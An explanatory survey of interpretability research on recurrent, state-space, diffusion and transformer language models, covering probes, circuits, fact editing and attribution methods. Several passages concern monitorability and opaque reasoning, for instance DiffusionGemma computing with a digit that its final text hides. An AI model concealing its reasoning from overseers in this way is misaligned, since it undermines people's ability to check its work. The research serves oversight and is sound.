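Probes and sparse autoencoders look for directions in a network's activations. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a network that stored information differently. They trained gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences correctly.

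The small networks used a method that resembles decimal notation. A single number can store the sequence 3, 7, 2 as 3.72. All three digits lie on the same line, and only their scale gives their position. The digits can be read back from the largest part to the smallest. Subtracting the 3 leaves 0.72, and the 7 is then the largest part. Subtracting 0.2 from 3.72 changes the second digit to 5. But no linear probe can read the second digit directly, because 3.72 and 8.72 are far apart and share it, while 3.72 and 3.82 are close together and don't. The networks did the same with vectors, giving each symbol a direction and each position a scale. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations", because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

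They tested this by editing the network's memory to replace one or more symbols, then checking whether it wrote the intended sequence. One kind of edit assumed a separate set of directions for each position, another assumed directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and a third assumed the onion method:

| Numbers in the state | Directions for positions | Directions for pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
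| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The small networks did not use separate directions, which would have been hard to fit. With 30 possible symbols and nine positions, they would have needed to distinguish 270 directions in a space of 48 or 64 dimensions, while the onion method required only 30. The larger networks had room for separate directions and used them. The onion edit worked on the larger networks too, probably because it could imitate the way their gates closed one after another.

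Autoregressive generation, which most language models share, contributed to the onion method along with the networks' small size. Small networks learned this representation, which linear tools can't find, when each symbol they wrote became part of the input for the next. That feedback let them subtract the symbol from memory. Networks of the same size that had to write the sequence without it used directions that an ordinary probe could read.

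It is unclear how often larger models use the onion method, which suits sequences that a network has to recall in order but does not help it look up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues think something similar could arise in LSTMs, state-space models and transformers, but they did not test any of these. The finding is still a reason for caution with linear tools in any architecture, because failing to find information with a linear probe does not prove that the information is absent.

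### Reading DiffusionGemma between steps

Google's DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transformer's structure but changes how it produces text. It revises each block of text in up to 48 steps, usually stopping after 12 to 16, and passes an internal vector for each position from one step to the next. If people can't read those vectors, the model can do much more hidden reasoning than an ordinary transformer.

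In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it came from. If the vectors between steps count as readable, the figure falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma's.

They had reason to expect the vectors to be readable, because each is an average of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is mostly a blend of those two. When Engels and colleagues removed the information about every word with a probability below 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining words matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the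 final text.

The model's reasoning was harder to interpret than its vectors. When it was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the explanation, its leading answer was at first 9. It then filled in the explanation and corrected the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence, replacing any final digit 3 with "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following numbers and only then replaced it, so the finished text did not show the digit that the calculation depended on.

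DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4 in tests of monitorability. But its answers in those tests spanned many blocks, which it writes in order, like an autoregressive model. Engels and colleagues did not measure monitorability within a single block. They also had difficulty getting the logit lens to work on the layers within a step, and listed this as an open problem.

A later study had more success with the standard tools. *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that probes for 56 concepts, trained on Gemma 4, largely kept their accuracy when applied to DiffusionGemma. Steering vectors for 11 concepts also largely kept working, as did a newer lens that estimates an activation's average effect on later output. The two models' activations showed a fairly large drop in similarity in the later layers, so representations can change considerably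 without making the tools useless.

This is encouraging for diffusion models converted from a transformer, but DiffusionGemma may have inherited its features from Gemma. A diffusion model trained from scratch, such as LLaDA, would be a better test of whether features depend on the objective. Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, as in *DLM-Scope* (2026). Some interpretability practices will need to change in either case. Barez and colleagues point out that many studies judge a model's behaviour by its next token, such as "yes" or "no" after a harmful request, but a diffusion model predicts many tokens at once.

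### Separating the data from the architecture

The models Wang and colleagues compared were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so the small gap between Mamba and Pythia shows that changing the architecture made little difference when the data stayed the same. It doesn't show how much the data contributed, which would require a Pythia model trained on different text. If that model's features matched the original Pythia's much less well than Mamba's did, the data would matter more than the architecture.

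Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, ran both halves of such an experiment for one kind of feature, the way language models represent numbers. They trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet model and an LSTM, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to tell from a number's input vector whether it was odd or even, and what its last digit was. Separately, they kept the transformer and altered the text. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random, but kept the overall frequency of each number the same. In these scores, 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

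| Network | Training text | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | original | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | original | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | original | about 0 | about 0 |
| Transformer | numbers replaced at random | about 0 | about 0 |

For the last digit, a score of 85 means the probe was right about 87% of the time. The transformer and the recurrent Gated DeltaNet learned much the same thing, so attention wasn't necessary to learn it. But the transformer learned nothing a probe could use when the numbers were unrelated to the surrounding text. Milder changes, such as shortening the passages or moving numbers into unrelated ones, also weakened the result.

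The LSTM shows that the data wasn't enough either. Its number vectors contained a pattern with a period of ten that was even stronger than the transformer's, but differences between numbers with the same last digit obscured it. Fu and colleagues found the pattern in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs. Anyone who looked only for the pattern would have concluded that all three networks represented numbers alike.

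Adding residual connections, the shortcuts that create the residual stream, brought the LSTM's probes above chance. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, also affected the probes. So the architecture mattered, but through a component that Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and the revived LSTMs share with the transformer. If language models had developed from recurrent networks of that kind, probes for features like these would probably have worked on them too. They might have failed on a plain stack of LSTM layers, even one trained on the same text.

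Fu and colleagues studied only numbers, and only the vectors that enter the first layer. Nobody has run the same two-sided experiment on the features that alignment researchers most want to find, such as those related to deception or refusal.

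## Circuits and attention heads in other architectures

A probe can find the same feature in a transformer and a Gated DeltaNet model without showing how either network uses it. To explain behaviour, researchers also look for circuits, sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable step of computation. In a transformer, only attention can move information between positions, so findings about circuits should depend more on the architecture than findings about features do.

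### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that an attention head does two separate jobs. One part sets which positions the information comes from, and the other sets what the head copies from them. If x_i is the residual-stream vector at position i, then, leaving out the scaling by √d,

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

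output_i = Σ_j α_ij W_OV x_j

Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights α_ij. W_QK combines the query and key matrices, and W_OV combines the value matrix with the matrix that writes the result back into the residual stream, so researchers can study the two parts separately. Elhage and colleagues ran a model once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights fixed. In a model with only attention layers, the next-token logits then depend linearly on the input tokens, which makes each head's contribution easy to calculate.

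In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, so attending to a word made the same word more likely to come next. Splitting each head into two matrices, W_QK and W_OV, explained some odd mistakes. A head that made both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also had to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because W_QK links "keep" to "in" and "at", W_OV links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither matrix combines all three words.

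With two layers, heads can work together. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later reaches A again. An induction head predicts B as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of B now also holds the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was A. B's position gets a high score.
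3. The second head copies B, which makes B more likely as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because B's position would hold no record of A when the head computed its key. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, so they weren't relying on which words usually go together. The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy strings seemed to use a longer version of this method, matching several symbols at once.

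Elhage and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they reported finding many induction heads in large models too.

### Tools that need attention weights

Several common tools work directly on the weights α_ij or on the matrices that produce them:

- Attention maps display the weights for a particular text.
- Attention rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributed to the output.
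- Attention knock-out removes the connection between two positions to test whether the model needed it.
- Freezing the weights isolates what each head copies.

These tools can be misleading even in a transformer. The attention map for an induction head shows a strong link from the second A to B, but not the previous-token head that made the link possible. A recurrent layer doesn't compute a separate weight for each pair of positions, because information from all the earlier tokens is mixed together in its state.

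Activation patching works on any network. Researchers run a model on two slightly different prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. This was the main method in the first circuit studies of Mamba.

### Finding the right name

One of the best-known transformer circuits completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, gets about 80% of these right. Its "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong name, John. Its "name-mover" heads attend from the final "to" back to the names and mainly copy the indirect object into the output, according to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025). Other heads partly counteract the name-mover heads by lowering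 the right name's score.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for a circuit with the same function in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. It used harder prompts with three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model has to name Lucas. The model got about 96% of such prompts right.

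A Mamba layer can move information between tokens through its recurrent state or through a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked the relevant information from moving between tokens in every layer, then unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was the first to be unblocked every time. It collected the names and wrote its result at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

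They could also change the answer by editing the input to layer 39's recurrent state. When they subtracted the average vector for one name and added the average for another, the model preferred the intended name more than 95% of the time. Vectors for a name's first mention worked in any of the first three name positions, but worked much less well in the positions of repeated names. Some earlier layer must therefore have distinguished repeated names from new ones, which the model needs to do to rule out the repeated names.

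Mamba thus performs the same function as GPT-2 small and also brings the name to the final token, but without heads. Layer 39's convolution shifts each name forward by one token before the state stores it, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. In principle, this would let a single Mamba layer do both steps of induction, by storing B under a key made from A. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the shift occurs, and they left open how the later layers decode the answer.

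### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared a Mamba model with the transformer Pythia, both with 2.8 billion parameters. They used activation patching to find where the models recall facts. Suppose a model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.80 after "Michael Jordan professionally played", but only 0.05 when Pelé replaces Jordan. If restoring one activation from the Jordan run raises the probability to 0.50, that activation's effect is

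(0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6

Across 400 facts, activations in Mamba had large effects at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Researchers had already found the same pattern in transformers.

The roles of individual components were less similar. In Pythia, the feed-forward layers mattered at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, and none of its components specialised in the subject this way. Its matrix that writes each block's output to the residual stream was important in both places.

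Sharma and colleagues then used ROME, the fact-editing method for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory. Given the vector k that represents a subject, it calculates a value v that would lead the model to a different answer, then makes a small change Δ so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v

In one example, the edit makes the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". To score well, an edit also had to work when the prompt was reworded and leave similar facts unchanged. In tests on 2,000 facts, edits to any of three matrices in Mamba scored well across a range of early and middle layers, and the output matrix worked best. But a successful edit is only weak evidence of where a fact is stored, because earlier work on transformers found that the best layers for editing aren't always the ones with the largest effects in patching.

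Attention knock-out worked only partly on Mamba. Sharma and colleagues couldn't cleanly remove what one token had received from another, because Mamba's convolution and a nonlinear function mix neighbouring tokens before they enter the state. They could only block a token's influence on all later tokens at once. Blocking non-subject words in the early and middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half. Blocking the subject lowered it in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. This suggests that Mamba, like transformers, first recognises the subject and later carries information about it towards the answer.

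Sharma and colleagues suspect that the task itself produces this pattern. A model that reads from left to right can't identify a subject until its last token, so that is the natural place to start recalling facts about it. A diffusion model without the mask would test this idea well because it can also use later tokens. If recall were still concentrated at the end of the subject, reading order would not be the explanation.

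### Learning from examples without attention

Induction heads are the leading explanation of how transformers learn from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) tested whether this ability needs attention by training 13 architectures from scratch: two transformers, three older recurrent networks including the LSTM, two convolutional networks, and six newer alternatives such as Mamba and RWKV. In the simplest task, the correct answer to a prompt such as "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b" was 3.

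All 13 architectures learned the easiest versions of fitting a line and sorting points into groups, but their results differed more as the tasks became harder. The older recurrent networks sometimes came close to the modern ones, but only with a few combinations of settings. In another experiment, the networks could label images either by memorising them or by using the examples in the prompt. The older recurrent networks strongly favoured memorising, even when nearly every prompt contained useful examples. In-context learning therefore doesn't require attention, but some architectures learn it much more easily.

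Lee and colleagues also trained models with about 33 million parameters on children's stories. During training, most of the architectures abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Other researchers had seen the same jump in transformers as induction heads formed. This suggests that networks without heads develop something with a similar function, but these experiments didn't identify the mechanism. One candidate is the linear attention that Zucchet and colleagues found in a small recurrent network they had trained to learn from examples.

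### Reading a plan inside an LSTM

An LSTM can do a long calculation in its state without outputting any intermediate steps, so overseers would want to know whether they could find a plan in that state. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that learned a box-pushing puzzle by reinforcement learning. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so a good player has to think ahead. The network has 1.29 million parameters and three convolutional LSTM layers, which it runs three times before each move.

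Linear probes on the network's state could predict which way boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. To find out whether the network used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the state to give a box a different direction. The network followed the edit 49% of the time. It often did not make moves that would have got a box stuck. When they counted a success if the network followed an edit to any of the three other directions, the rate was 82%.

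The plan also improved when the network had more time. Six extra steps of computation at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network had learned to gain time by walking in circles, and its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times. An overseer who saw only the moves might have mistaken the detours for aimless wandering.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read much of the planning method directly from the weights. The network's state holds grids, or channels, that each match the layout of the board. Many channels represent a direction, and high activation at a square means a box or the player will move that way from there. Some of the weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase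 its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The weights showed that competing paths suppress one another and the stronger one wins, whereas the 2024 study had found, with low confidence, no clear sign that the network compared several plans. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level.

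Interpretability researchers can therefore find a working plan in a network without attention or training on text. Sokoban made this easier than it would be in a language model, because the network's state has the same layout as the board. A recurrent language model's state has no such layout, and its plans could be about anything.

### Rebuilding the tools for Mamba

Some tools that seem to require attention have close equivalents, because a Mamba layer's output can also be written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expanded the state-space update for a single channel:

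y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, with α_ij = C_i (A_i × A_{i−1} × … × A_{j+1}) B_j

B_j sets how strongly token j enters the state, the A terms set how much of it survives, and C_i sets how strongly it affects the output at position i. Suppose the state has one entry, B₁ is 2, C₄ is 0.5, and the A terms at tokens 2, 3 and 4 are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The first token's weight at the fourth position is then 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) × 2 = 0.405.

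The weights α_ij form a "hidden attention" matrix that researchers can display or use for attention rollout. But these weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. There are also about a thousand times as many matrices as in a comparable transformer. Ali and colleagues averaged the matrices over channels, which could hide a channel with an unusual role.

They tested the maps on photographs by checking how well the maps separated the main object from the background. With attention rollout, the maps classified 71.0% of pixels correctly for a Mamba model and 66.8% for a transformer. With a method that also used gradients, the figures were 74.7% for the Mamba model and 79.3% for the transformer. Hidden attention still doesn't allow a clean knock-out, because the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the matrix applies.

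Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and divides it among the components of each layer, working back to the input tokens. The total should stay the same at every layer, or the method will exaggerate some contributions and understate others. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simple version of the method broke this rule in three parts of Mamba: the activation function, the input-dependent state update and the gate that multiplies the state's output.

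If the gate multiplies 3 by 2, the output is 6. The simple method multiplies each input by its gradient, so it assigns 3 × 2 = 6 to the first number and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second, a total of 12. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treated half of the product as a constant, which gives each number 3 and restores the total to 6. They made similar changes to the other two parts. In their tests, the repaired method explained predictions far better than the alternatives, including those based on hidden attention.

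Such repairs take some mathematics but little new code, so interpretability researchers in a world of Mamba models would probably have developed similar tools and made some of the same findings. Copying a name and recalling a fact at the end of a subject seem to follow from the task, since both appear in models with and without attention. But the split between W_QK and W_OV is specific to attention, as are the particular heads that researchers have named.

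### Hybrids and larger models

More of the research on attention heads might apply to hybrids, because the ones tested seem to rely on their attention layers for lookup. If the same is true of Kimi K3, researchers should look for induction heads in its full-attention layers. But recurrent layers also influence what attention looks up, so one of them might do the job of the previous-token head. A tool that traced only connections between heads would then miss that half of the circuit.

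Sparse attention makes heads even harder to interpret. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, a separate component selects which earlier tokens the heads can use, so W_QK no longer fully determines where a head attends. DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges older tokens into groups, so an attention map can't show which token in a group mattered.

Some obstacles to analysis come from parts of a model other than attention, such as the mixture of experts used in many large models. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation can change which experts later layers use, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the patch from the effect of the new experts. A large transformer with a mixture of experts can therefore be harder to analyse than a small Mamba model.

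The Mamba model that Sharma and colleagues studied has about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3, and the one Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied is even smaller. Both studies examined tasks with one-word answers. They are good evidence that simple circuits have counterparts in models without attention, but they don't show whether the circuits behind deception or long-term planning in a large language model would have them too.
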